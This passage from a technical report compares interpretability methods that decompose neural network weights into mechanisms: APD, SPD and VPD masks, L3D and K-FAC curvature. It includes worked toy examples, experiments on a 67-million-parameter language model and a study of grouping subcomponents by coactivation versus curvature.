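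Model size is worth varying too, because the same edit might remove different abilities from models of different sizes. *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests that competition for neurons keeps small models from learning rare or complex tasks. Merullo and colleagues edited a model with 1 billion parameters but tested only its recitation and perplexity. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these experiments.

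## How does mask-based parameter decomposition find parts of the weights?

Mask-based parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms by switching off parts of its weights. It determines which parts the network can do without on each input, whereas K-FAC ranks components by their average effect on the loss. A rarely used part can therefore still count as essential on the few inputs where it matters. The first version, APD, appeared in January 2025, followed by SPD in June 2025. In 2026, VPD extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters.

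### What makes a good decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to have four properties:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible, for example because it has low rank.
- Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Most of the reasoning comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which looks for the shortest description of what a network does on each input. Its example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. If a single mechanism holds this fact, it should correspond to one direction in parameter space. Setting the weights along that direction to zero should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

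The two-weight model from the first section shows why simplicity has to be a separate requirement. The network needs w₁ on 50% of inputs and w₂ on 1%, never both on the same input, so it needs an average of 0.51 parts per input whether the weights are two separate parts or a single part. Using few parts per input therefore isn't enough to separate mechanisms that are never active together. A limit on rank does separate them, because in a 2 × 2 weight matrix each weight alone has rank one, while the two together have rank two.

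The fourth property rules out parts that have nothing to do with how the network works. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes an extreme case. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each of the original network's tasks, then adds a part equal to the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The parts add up to the original weights, and a single expert is enough for any input. But the experts may solve their tasks in a completely different way from the original network. Removing only some of the unneeded parts reveals the problem, because the remaining unneeded parts no longer cancel out and the output changes.

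Under this rule, two parts that cancel each other on an input both count as needed, even if removing them together has no effect. The rule doesn't always give a unique answer. If either of two parts is enough on its own, a method can treat either one as needed and the other as removable.

### APD: choosing parts by gradient

APD (Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition) learns parts P₁, P₂, … that are each as large as the whole network. Each training step works like this:

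1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and estimate how much each part matters to the output.
2. Rank the estimates across the batch and keep only the parts with the highest ones. A preset number, k, determines how many parts stay active per input on average.
3. Add up the active parts and run the network again with the resulting weights.
4. Update the parts to bring the second output closer to the original output and the sum of all the parts closer to the original weights. A penalty on the singular values of the active parts also pushes them towards low rank.

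For a network with d outputs, the estimate in the first step is

A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)²].

Here ∇fₒ(x) is the gradient of output o with respect to the weights, so its product with P_c estimates how much that output would change if P_c were removed. For the input (0, 1) in the two-weight model, the estimate is about 0.71 for the part containing w₂ and 0 for the part containing w₁, which correctly identifies the part the network needs.

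APD therefore shares L3D's assumption that gradients at the trained weights predict the effects of large changes. It would fail in the same way on the saturated output σ(20w) from the L3D section. Unlike L3D, APD runs the network with only the selected parts, so a wrong selection causes an error in the output. But training on that error can correct only the selected parts, not the one that was wrongly left out.

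In toy networks, APD found the mechanisms that researchers expected. One network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), each for a different input, with only 50 neurons. APD learned a part for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. The researchers then switched off half of the parts at random. The error rose only slightly if the parts for the active inputs stayed on, but rose sharply if those parts were switched off. Some parts also handled a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

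*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains why APD was impractical beyond toy networks. Each part takes as much memory as the original network. The researcher has to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms a typical input uses, and the results depend heavily on the choice. The rank penalty also shrinks the parts, which conflicts with the requirement that they add up to the original weights. Finally, APD needs a separate backward pass for every output to compute its estimates, which would mean 50,277 passes for a language model with 50,277 possible next tokens.

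### SPD: random masks

SPD (Stochastic Parameter Decomposition) uses smaller parts and tries out removals instead of estimating their effects from gradients. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, U_c, to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and they don't have to be perpendicular, so SPD can represent mechanisms in superposition.

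For each input x, SPD predicts the causal importance g_c(x) of every subcomponent, a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the network can do without the subcomponent entirely, and 1 means that it needs the whole subcomponent. At 0.95, SPD can shrink the subcomponent by up to 5% without significantly affecting the output. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

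where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore always lies between g_c(x) and 1.

Suppose the network needs a subcomponent but its predicted importance is only 0.2. Its masks will average 0.6, so the network's output will usually be wrong, and training will raise the importance. If the network doesn't use the subcomponent, the masks make no difference and its importance can fall to zero.

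SPD trains the subcomponents and the importance predictions together, using the loss

L = L_weights + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃L_importance.

- L_weights is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- L_random measures how far the masked network's output is from the original output.
- L_layer measures the same thing when SPD masks only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
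- L_importance is the sum of |g_c(x)|ᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive constant. It pushes importances towards zero. Without it, SPD could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything.

A tiny neural network predicts each subcomponent's importance from a single number, the strength of the layer's input along V_c. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that this number may not be enough in larger models, because later layers can affect whether a subcomponent matters.

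The table compares APD and SPD on the standard toy model of superposition. Direction is the average cosine similarity between the original weights for each feature and the best-matching part. Length is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both.

| Toy network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 hidden neurons | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
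| 40 features, 10 hidden neurons | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the right directions, but APD's parts are 6–11% too short. The researchers also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of each network. In the smaller network, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, which is the minimum because that matrix has rank two. Each matrix had 20 subcomponents available, and the unused ones stayed close to zero. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this network.

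In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into one part per function. The weights leading out of the neurons seem to be the rank-50 mechanism, described earlier, that APD split into about 100 parts. SPD found 50 subcomponents in these weights, and they were all active together whichever function the network computed.

SPD has no k, but its results still depend on β₃. When β₃ was too low, several subcomponents were active for the same function. When it was too high, SPD split the rank-50 mechanism into about 100 pieces, much as APD had. In networks with two or three layers, the results also varied with the random starting point.

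*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended SPD from these toy networks to transformers. It found induction heads in a small transformer trained to continue repeated sequences, and also decomposed a single layer of GPT2-small. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had yet measured how well SPD's decompositions perform with masks deliberately chosen to be the worst possible.

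### VPD: deliberately harmful masks

Random sampling can miss harmful combinations of mask values because they are extremely unlikely. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of zero on some input. Half of them add 1 to an output and half subtract 1, so together they add nothing. Random masks shrink both groups by similar amounts, so the output typically changes by only about 3. But a mask that keeps all the positive subcomponents and removes all the negative ones changes the output by 50. SPD is very unlikely to sample a mask close to this one, so it could treat all 100 subcomponents as unneeded.

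VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition) searches for such masks. It starts with a set of masks and repeatedly adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase the error in the network's output. Each mask must stay between the subcomponent's importance and 1, so the search can't weaken a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Training then changes the subcomponents or raises their importances to reduce the error. VPD also keeps SPD's random masks.

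VPD's loss has five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder.

L_frequency addresses the problem that one subcomponent can combine two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't always prevent this, because two mechanisms can sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix, and L_importance doesn't penalize combining them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

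To discourage such combinations, L_frequency weights each use of a subcomponent by a factor that grows with how often the network uses it. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on n tokens in a batch and 0 on the rest, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If two mechanisms are each active on 100 tokens, keeping them separate gives a total of about 1,332, while combining them gives about 1,530.

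The remainder is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD treats it as an extra part, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. VPD assigns the remainder zero importance and uses L_remainder to keep it small. Otherwise, VPD could leave parts of the network's computation unexplained in the remainder.

### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and used VPD to decompose all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They did not decompose the remaining parameters, which are in the embeddings that convert between tokens and activations.

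VPD could use 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 had a meaningful average importance. An average token used 205 of these, or about 2%. Of those 205, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 were in the second.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when researchers remove different subcomponents. The remainder is included only in the first row. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

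| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises perplexity by about 26%. The model still writes similar text, but the discarded subcomponents did something useful. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training. VPD achieved a similar figure while replacing every layer, though in a far smaller model.

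The model is much less robust to deliberately harmful masks. After 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, the KL divergence between the masked and original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, at which point Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust at all. VPD therefore meets the fourth requirement only when the search for harmful masks is limited.

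Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and superposition may be one reason. Overlapping mechanisms can each add a little interference to the output even when they aren't in use, and a long enough search could find masks that make all the interference point in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

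There is better evidence that VPD doesn't produce extra parts when it is allowed more subcomponents. Transcoders tend to split a general feature into several narrower ones as their dictionaries grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues made VPD's maximum number of subcomponents eight times larger, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If VPD split one mechanism into several near-copies and treated only one as needed, the masks would often leave the others partly on, making the output too large.

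VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach a given loss. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce the output of one layer at a time, while VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, although its performance depended less on the objective used for testing.

Some subcomponents describe computations that several attention heads share. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much to attend to each. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is active on 97% of tokens and one key subcomponent on almost 100%, and together they direct attention to the most recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly weakened this behavior in every head that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable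 effect on average attention. VPD can therefore find mechanisms that the network uses almost all the time, as well as rare ones.

### How the model predicts "her"

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining subcomponent directly affects the others.

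Using both random and deliberately harmful masks, they found that 150 subcomponents mattered. The two strongest influences on "her" came from separate pathways:

- One pathway starts at "princess". Subcomponents in the first MLP respond to words about women, and attention in the last layer carries this information to the next token, "lost". Removing the last subcomponent in the pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his".
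- The other pathway starts at "lost". It recognizes the word as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely to follow.

When the researchers looked only for subcomponents that were enough to produce "her", they found six, nearly all from these two pathways. Those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. They also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But deliberately harmful masks on the other subcomponents reduced the probability to less than 0.0005, which means many of those subcomponents must also affect the prediction. They might, for example, suppress other words.

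Random masks didn't solve this problem. The researchers selected 14 subcomponents using random masks alone, and harmful masks again reduced the probability to less than 0.0005. With the full set of 150 subcomponents, harmful masks reduced it only to 0.443. This result supports VPD's main change to SPD, although the experiment tested how to choose among existing subcomponents rather than how to learn them.

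For "The prince lost", the same procedure found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess example. A smaller set of six was enough to predict "his", and some of those six respond to both men and women. When run on the princess sentence with only those six, the model still predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

These pathways explain more than a list of top examples because they show which information moves between tokens and in which layer. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand all 150 subcomponents. The researchers also caution that the estimated influences apply only to one prompt, because they summarize nonlinear interactions using local gradients. VPD avoids using gradients to determine which subcomponents matter, but this way of tracing circuits relies on a local approximation again.

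### Editing one subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues also used VPD to change the model's behavior. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons in ordinary text. They replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning can cause fewer unwanted changes. The researchers trained a small low-rank addition to the same weight matrix. With 10 training examples, it caused fewer unwanted changes than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both places. The researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples, so the fine-tuning also benefited from VPD.

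The edit supports the researchers' interpretation of the subcomponent, since they predicted the effect before making the edit. It doesn't show that this subcomponent contains the whole mechanism for emoticons, because at least five others in the same matrix respond to the first characters of emoticons.

### What mask-based decomposition costs

Rank-one subcomponents take far less memory than APD's parts. In the 67-million-parameter model, each subcomponent has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. Together, the 38,912 subcomponents contain between 60 million and 150 million numbers, two to five times the number of weights they describe. The same number of APD parts would contain about 1.1 trillion.

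Training VPD still takes a lot of compute, because it learns all the subcomponents and their importances together and each search for harmful masks runs the network forwards and backwards many times. K-FAC needs only statistics from a sample of text and the eigenvectors of small matrices, so Merullo and colleagues could use it on a model with 7 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

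Mask-based methods also require researchers to choose many settings. VPD's loss has five coefficients, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their penalties are the best. In toy networks, researchers can adjust the settings until they recover the known mechanisms. In a language model, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of active subcomponents and the error under harmful masks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking whether the method recovers it.

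Researchers also have to group the subcomponents into mechanisms. The rank-50 mechanism in the toy network appears as 50 separate subcomponents, and many other sets of 50 would add up to the same matrix. In the toy networks, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method that groups subcomponents to give a short overall description. They rarely used it because most individual subcomponents already seemed interpretable. The grouping has therefore been tested much less than the subcomponents. Curvature might be another way to group subcomponents, since it can measure how changes to different ones interact.

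## Do these methods find the same parts as mask-based decomposition?

The methods don't necessarily find the same parts, even in a network small enough to work out by hand. L3D and mask-based methods can identify the same inputs as sharing a mechanism but assign different directions to that mechanism, and the K-FAC basis can mix mechanisms that the other two separate. As of October 2026, only one direct comparison of curvature and masks appears to exist. It tests whether curvature can group parts that SPD or VPD has already learned, which is a narrower question than whether curvature would find the same parts.

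The table compares what the approaches assume. "Masks" refers to SPD and VPD.

| | L3D | K-FAC basis | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object decomposed | Gradients of single examples | Average curvature of one weight matrix | The weights |
| Perpendicular parts | Not required | Always | Not required |
| Number of parts | Any | One per weight in the matrix | Any |
| Parts sum to the weights | No | Yes, after scaling by their coefficients | Yes (approximately in SPD) |
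| Parts can span several matrices | Yes | No | Only after clustering |
| Change to the weights | Infinitesimal | Infinitesimal | Partial or complete removal |
| Labels | None; uses another example's output | Sampled from the model's predictions | None; uses the model's own output |
| Main cost | A separate gradient for each example | One pass over a text sample, then eigenvectors | Many runs of the masked network |
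| Largest model tried | One block of TinyStories-8M | Three layers of OLMo-2 7B | All layers of a 67M model; one matrix of an 8B model |

The K-FAC components add up to the weights, but this isn't evidence that they are mechanisms, because any complete set of perpendicular directions would do the same. In SPD and VPD, the parts must both add up to the weights and reproduce the network's output when masks remove some of them, which is a stricter requirement.

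The row on changes to the weights covers only the changes each method uses to find its parts. Chrisman et al. and Merullo et al. also test their parts with larger changes.

### Cost and model size

Token counts give a rough idea of the difference in computation. L3D processed 16 million tokens to decompose the block of TinyStories-8M, while Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million in a model almost a thousand times larger. *Weights Read and Write Features* trained VPD on 2 billion tokens for each weight matrix it decomposed. The full gap is even larger because VPD also searches repeatedly for harmful masks.

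Those experiments are also the largest test of masks so far. The researchers used VPD to decompose one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They gave a language model four text examples that activate one component and a fifth that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
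|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with a local loss | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

ASPD, the paper's own method, decomposes activations and weights jointly and requires the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. VPD learns from the model's final output, so in a deep model its training signal must pass back through many layers. The researchers blame this for VPD's poor results, but adding a similar local requirement to VPD helped only slightly.

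VPD also did badly when the researchers deleted components from the weights. They chose the components that seemed to affect a given activation feature most, then checked how far the change was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting VPD's components was 0.9 times as selective as deleting random ones, compared with 6.7 times for ASPD's.

These results come from researchers who tested VPD as a competitor to their own method, and VPD has many settings that could need adjusting for a new model. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed all the layers of their model together, rather than a single matrix. Still, nobody has yet shown that masks produce interpretable parts in a model with billions of parameters, and nobody has shown this for the K-FAC basis either. Merullo and colleagues studied large bands of K-FAC components rather than interpreting each one.

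### How L3D's gradients are related to curvature

L3D and the K-FAC basis start from closely related quantities. Neither paper spells out the connection, but it follows in a few steps from the formula for L3D's gradient. With squared error, the gradient for an input x and a reference example x′ is

∇D = Jᵀ(f(x) − f(x′)),

where J again lists how each output responds to each weight. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose and averaging over inputs and references gives its second moment:

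E[∇D ∇Dᵀ] = E[Jᵀ S J], with S(x) = E[(f(x) − f(x′))(f(x) − f(x′))ᵀ].

S is an average over the references x′, so it describes how far, and in which directions, other outputs lie from the output for x. If S were the identity matrix, the second moment would be E[JᵀJ], the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher for squared error. The second moment of L3D's gradients is therefore also a curvature matrix, but it gives more weight to output directions in which the network's outputs differ a lot. It is the exact Hessian of a behavioral loss that weights changes in the output by S.

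For a classifier or language model, L3D and the Fisher differ in their choice of reference. If D is the KL divergence Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ/pᵢ), where p is the model's prediction and y is the reference, its gradient with respect to the model's scores is p − y. Both use this gradient, but L3D takes y from another example, while the Fisher uses a label drawn from p.

This matters for confident predictions, which have little Fisher curvature. In the earlier example of two possible next words, it was only about 0.001 for a word with a probability of 0.999. If the reference is an undecided prediction of 0.5 for each word, L3D's squared gradient is 0.499², or about 0.25. A mechanism behind very confident answers can therefore look flat in the K-FAC basis and still produce large gradients in L3D. (With the two distributions swapped in the KL divergence, L3D's gradient would also shrink as the model became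 more confident.)

The two methods also use the second moment differently. For any n, the top n eigenvectors reconstruct the gradients with the lowest average squared error of any n directions, provided every gradient can use all n. L3D lets each gradient use only a few directions, which can favor a different set. It also uses the individual gradients, which contain information that the average discards. Many different collections of gradients have the same second moment, and therefore the same eigenvectors, even if different mechanisms produced them.

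### Two overlapping mechanisms

A small example, invented for this report, shows how much the answers can differ. Let the weight matrix W be the 2 × 2 identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Half of the inputs are u = (1, 0) and the other half are v = (0.6, 0.8). The network has two mechanisms, one that maps u to u and one that maps v to v. They overlap because u and v aren't perpendicular.

With squared error, the K-FAC factor G is the identity. The other factor is

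A = ½(uuᵀ + vvᵀ) = [[0.68, 0.24], [0.24, 0.32]].

Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. Neither eigenvector corresponds to a single mechanism. Because u and v have equal lengths and are equally common, the first eigenvector points halfway between them and the second points along their difference.

L3D's gradient is zero when the input and reference are the same. The other two pairs, u with v and v with u, give the gradients (u − v)uᵀ and (v − u)vᵀ. A dictionary with one subnetwork that reads u and another that reads v can reconstruct each gradient exactly with a single subnetwork. The eigenvectors must be combined to reconstruct the gradients exactly. If L3D could use only the first eigenvector, the relative error would be 45%.

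Mask-based parts have to satisfy a further condition. The part for u must contribute nothing when the input is v, because otherwise removing it would change the output for v. It therefore has to read a direction perpendicular to v, and the two parts must add up to the identity. The solution is

W = u(1, −0.75) + v(0, 1.25),

where each bracket is a row vector. The first part turns u into u and v into zero, and the second does the opposite.

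| Method | First part reads | Second part reads |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC basis | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, −2)/√5 |
| L3D | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Masks | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |

Suppose the curvature edit drops the components that read the flatter direction. Both u and v then produce the output (0.8, 0.4), the point midway between them. The edit has merged the two mechanisms rather than deleting either one, so the network still responds to both inputs but no longer distinguishes them. In contrast, removing the second mask-based part reduces the output for v to zero and leaves the output for u unchanged.

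The result of the edit depends on how often each input occurs. If v made up only 1% of the inputs, the top eigenvector would lie almost exactly along u. Dropping the flatter direction would then leave u nearly unchanged and reduce v to about (0.6, 0), its component along u. The edit would remove what distinguishes the rare mechanism and keep what it shares with the common one. This is closer to what Merullo and colleagues want for memorized text, though it doesn't remove the rare mechanism completely.

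K-FAC couldn't have identified u and v here, even with a perfect estimate of A. A second network could have the same W, with half of its inputs along the first eigenvector with length √1.6 and half along the second with length √0.4. It would have exactly the same A and G as the first network, but its mechanisms would be the two eigenvectors, so only information about individual inputs can distinguish the two networks.

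L3D and the masks separate the same two mechanisms, but their read directions differ. The cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) is only 0.8, as it is for the other pair. A researcher who compared only the vectors might conclude that the methods disagreed, so it would be fairer to compare which inputs each part responds to. L3D also has its own version of the masks' directions in its encoder, where a row that ignores the overlap is (1, −0.75), as in the earlier example with these two vectors.

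The difference does matter when someone changes the weights. Moving W along L3D's subnetwork for u also changes the output for v, by 60% as much as the output for u. Moving W along a matrix that has the same output direction but reads (1, −0.75) changes only the output for u. In this example, L3D's encoder therefore contains a more selective edit than the subnetwork does. L3D's subnetworks also write only along u − v, the one direction in which the outputs differ, while the masked parts write u and v, the outputs the network produces.

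When inputs are nearly perpendicular, L3D's read directions and the masks nearly coincide. In the toy model of superposition, the five input features are exactly perpendicular before the network compresses them, which helps explain why L3D and SPD both recovered a part for each feature there. In a language model, a layer usually receives overlapping features, and there may be more of them than dimensions. With three different inputs in two dimensions, for example, no read direction can respond to one without responding to at least one of the others. Masks can then separate the mechanisms only if later nonlinear steps remove the interference, or if the training loss allows some error.

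### Parts that small changes miss

The previous example is linear, so the effect of a small change to a weight predicts the effect of removing it. This prediction fails in a network with one saturated neuron. Let the output be tanh(wx), with w = 5 and x = 1. The output is 0.9999, and its slope with respect to w is only about 0.0002 because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. Yet setting w to zero changes the output to 0.

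| Quantity | Local estimate | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when w is removed | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| Rise in squared-error loss | 0.0000004 | 0.5 |

The curvature estimate is wrong by a factor of more than a million because it squares a tiny slope. In a larger network, the K-FAC basis would put this weight near the bottom of the spectrum, and L3D could miss it, as in the earlier example of a saturated logistic output. The network may depend on the weight for every input, but the weight would look the same as one that is flat because it is rarely or never used.

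Masks can reveal that the weight is needed, but it may take several tries. If the predicted importance is 0, SPD multiplies w by a random number between 0 and 1. The output stays within 0.1 of its original value unless that number is below 0.29, so about 71% of random masks would make the weight look unimportant. Training would still raise the predicted importance, because the remaining masks cause large errors, but it might not reach 1, since even half the weight gives an output of 0.987. VPD uses gradients to search for harmful masks, and these would be almost zero if the search started close to the original weight, so its additional random masks are useful in such cases.

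Attention can saturate in a similar way. If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, small changes to the weights that produce its queries and keys hardly affect where it attends, but removing those weights could spread the attention over the whole text.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* abandons APD's estimates partly because gradients are unreliable. It cites evidence that gradient-based attributions often poorly approximate the effect of a removal, and that some fail basic sanity checks. The measurements by Zhang and Wang described earlier support this, but they cover activations, not weights. Nobody has measured how often trained language models contain weights like w, so it isn't clear how much of a network L3D or K-FAC would miss for this reason.

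The methods can also disagree in the other direction. L3D can include connections whose weights are zero, which masks never select because removing a zero weight has no effect.

Removing parts is also a limited test. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that ablations are not truly causal, because the effect of removing one subcomponent depends on its interactions with the rest of the model.

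### One edit with two sources of directions

Although the K-FAC basis and masks find directions differently, researchers have used them in nearly the same edit. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* suppresses a subcomponent that writes u and reads v by changing the weights to

W − (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are u and v scaled to length 1. Merullo and colleagues do the same thing when they set one coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ to zero. The only difference for a single pair of directions is where the directions come from.

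The masks came from two sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD used 96 subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first layer's MLP, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing an athlete's subcomponents made the correct sport much less likely in his sentence and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the researchers had to suppress the subcomponents for both his first and last names to get the largest effect. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

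The curvature edit also impairs recall of facts, but it removes many components, in late layers of a different model. If low curvature marks rarely used weights, the loss over a large sample of text should be fairly flat along the directions for Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. No one appears to have measured this. The two edits could both affect factual recall while acting on unrelated directions, for instance if one disrupts the step that looks up a fact and the other disrupts the step that turns it into a word.

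The SPD result warrants caution because most of GPT-2's weights do nothing important for these two sentences, so SPD could build a new, simpler circuit out of the unused weights. To make this harder, the researchers added training losses that replace only some layers at a time. They also checked the edit on 100 artificial examples about the same facts.

The edit itself can also remove too little. In the earlier example with two overlapping inputs, the mask-based part for u writes (1, 0) and reads (1, −0.75). Subtracting that part sets the output for u to zero, but applying the formula above to the same directions leaves 36% of that output. This is because the formula removes only what W contains along one perpendicular projection. With K-FAC's perpendicular components, the two operations are identical.

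### Grouping subcomponents by curvature

Curvature could also help to group the subcomponents from SPD and VPD into mechanisms, as mentioned earlier. For two parts of the same matrix, U₁V₁ᵀ and U₂V₂ᵀ, K-FAC estimates that removing both raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects plus

(U₁ᵀGU₂)(V₁ᵀAV₂).

A large interaction between two parts means that removing one changes how much removing the other affects the loss. But two parts of the same mechanism can have zero interaction. If G is the identity and the parts write in perpendicular directions, the first factor is zero even if the network always uses them together.

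In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten similarity measures for this grouping step. The study was available on Goodfire's sharing site in September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Mayner set out to show that a Fisher-based measure would beat coactivation, which groups subcomponents by whether the network needs them on the same inputs. He declared the prediction and the criteria for judging it in advance, and reports that the prediction failed.

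The main test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD. The correct groups were known from the networks' weights. Mayner gave the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. He also calculated how often a measure gives a pair from the same mechanism a higher score than a pair from different mechanisms, where 0.5 is chance.

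| Measure of similarity | Adjusted Rand index | Ranking of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Tangent-field (also gradient-based) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |

Coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly, while Fisher cosine, which uses only output gradients, did no better than the shuffled control. K-FAC, which also takes the input side into account, scored 0.80 on the VPD networks but only about 0.06 on the SPD networks, judging from the averages. The VPD score covers fewer weights because Mayner excluded two output matrices from each of those networks after they failed a quality check.

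K-FAC's two scores in the table are compatible because a measure can rank most pairs correctly and still produce poor groups. Suppose there are 100 mechanisms with two subcomponents each. Then 100 pairs belong together and 19,800 do not. At a ranking score of 0.94, a correct pair would on average rank below about 6% of the incorrect ones, or roughly 1,200 pairs. K-FAC contains a good deal of information about which subcomponents belong together, but not enough for the clustering algorithm to group them well.

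The test favors coactivation. SPD and VPD learn the subcomponents and their causal importances together, and coactivation compares those same importances. The toy networks' mechanisms are also active on different inputs from one another, so parts of the same mechanism are almost certain to be active together. The result is good evidence that curvature is a poor replacement for coactivation after mask-based training. The test doesn't cover L3D, which learns its own directions from gradients, or the edit that removes memorized text, which doesn't group anything.

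### The 67-million-parameter model

Mayner then grouped the subcomponents of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. He had planned to take training and test texts from different documents, but the data had no document labels, so he instead ensured that no exact text sequence appeared in both sets. This protects less against overlap, since a training sequence and a test sequence could still come from the same document. He settled on the new protocol before calculating any test results.

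Nobody knows the correct groups in this model, so Mayner measured how much its predictions changed when it ran with only some of the groups. He summarized this in a single number, where lower is better. He chose 1,024 groups using separate validation texts, on which the three main measures averaged 0.008.

| Measure of similarity | Score relative to coactivation |
|---|---|
| Control that ignores direction | 0.0070 worse |
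| K-FAC | 0.0109 worse |
| Fisher cosine | 0.0113 worse |
| Tangent-field | 0.0129 worse |

The gaps are large compared with the validation average. K-FAC also did worse than a control that ignores the directions of the output gradients, so these results give no sign that its curvature information improved the groups.

Mayner also tested two behaviors, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model should continue with "her". Removing the groups selected by coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for K-FAC's groups. When the model ran with only the selected groups, coactivation's groups restored 99.9% of the log-probability lost by switching everything off, while K-FAC's restored 0.1%. The pattern was similar for both behaviors, although the pronoun test had only 16 prompts.

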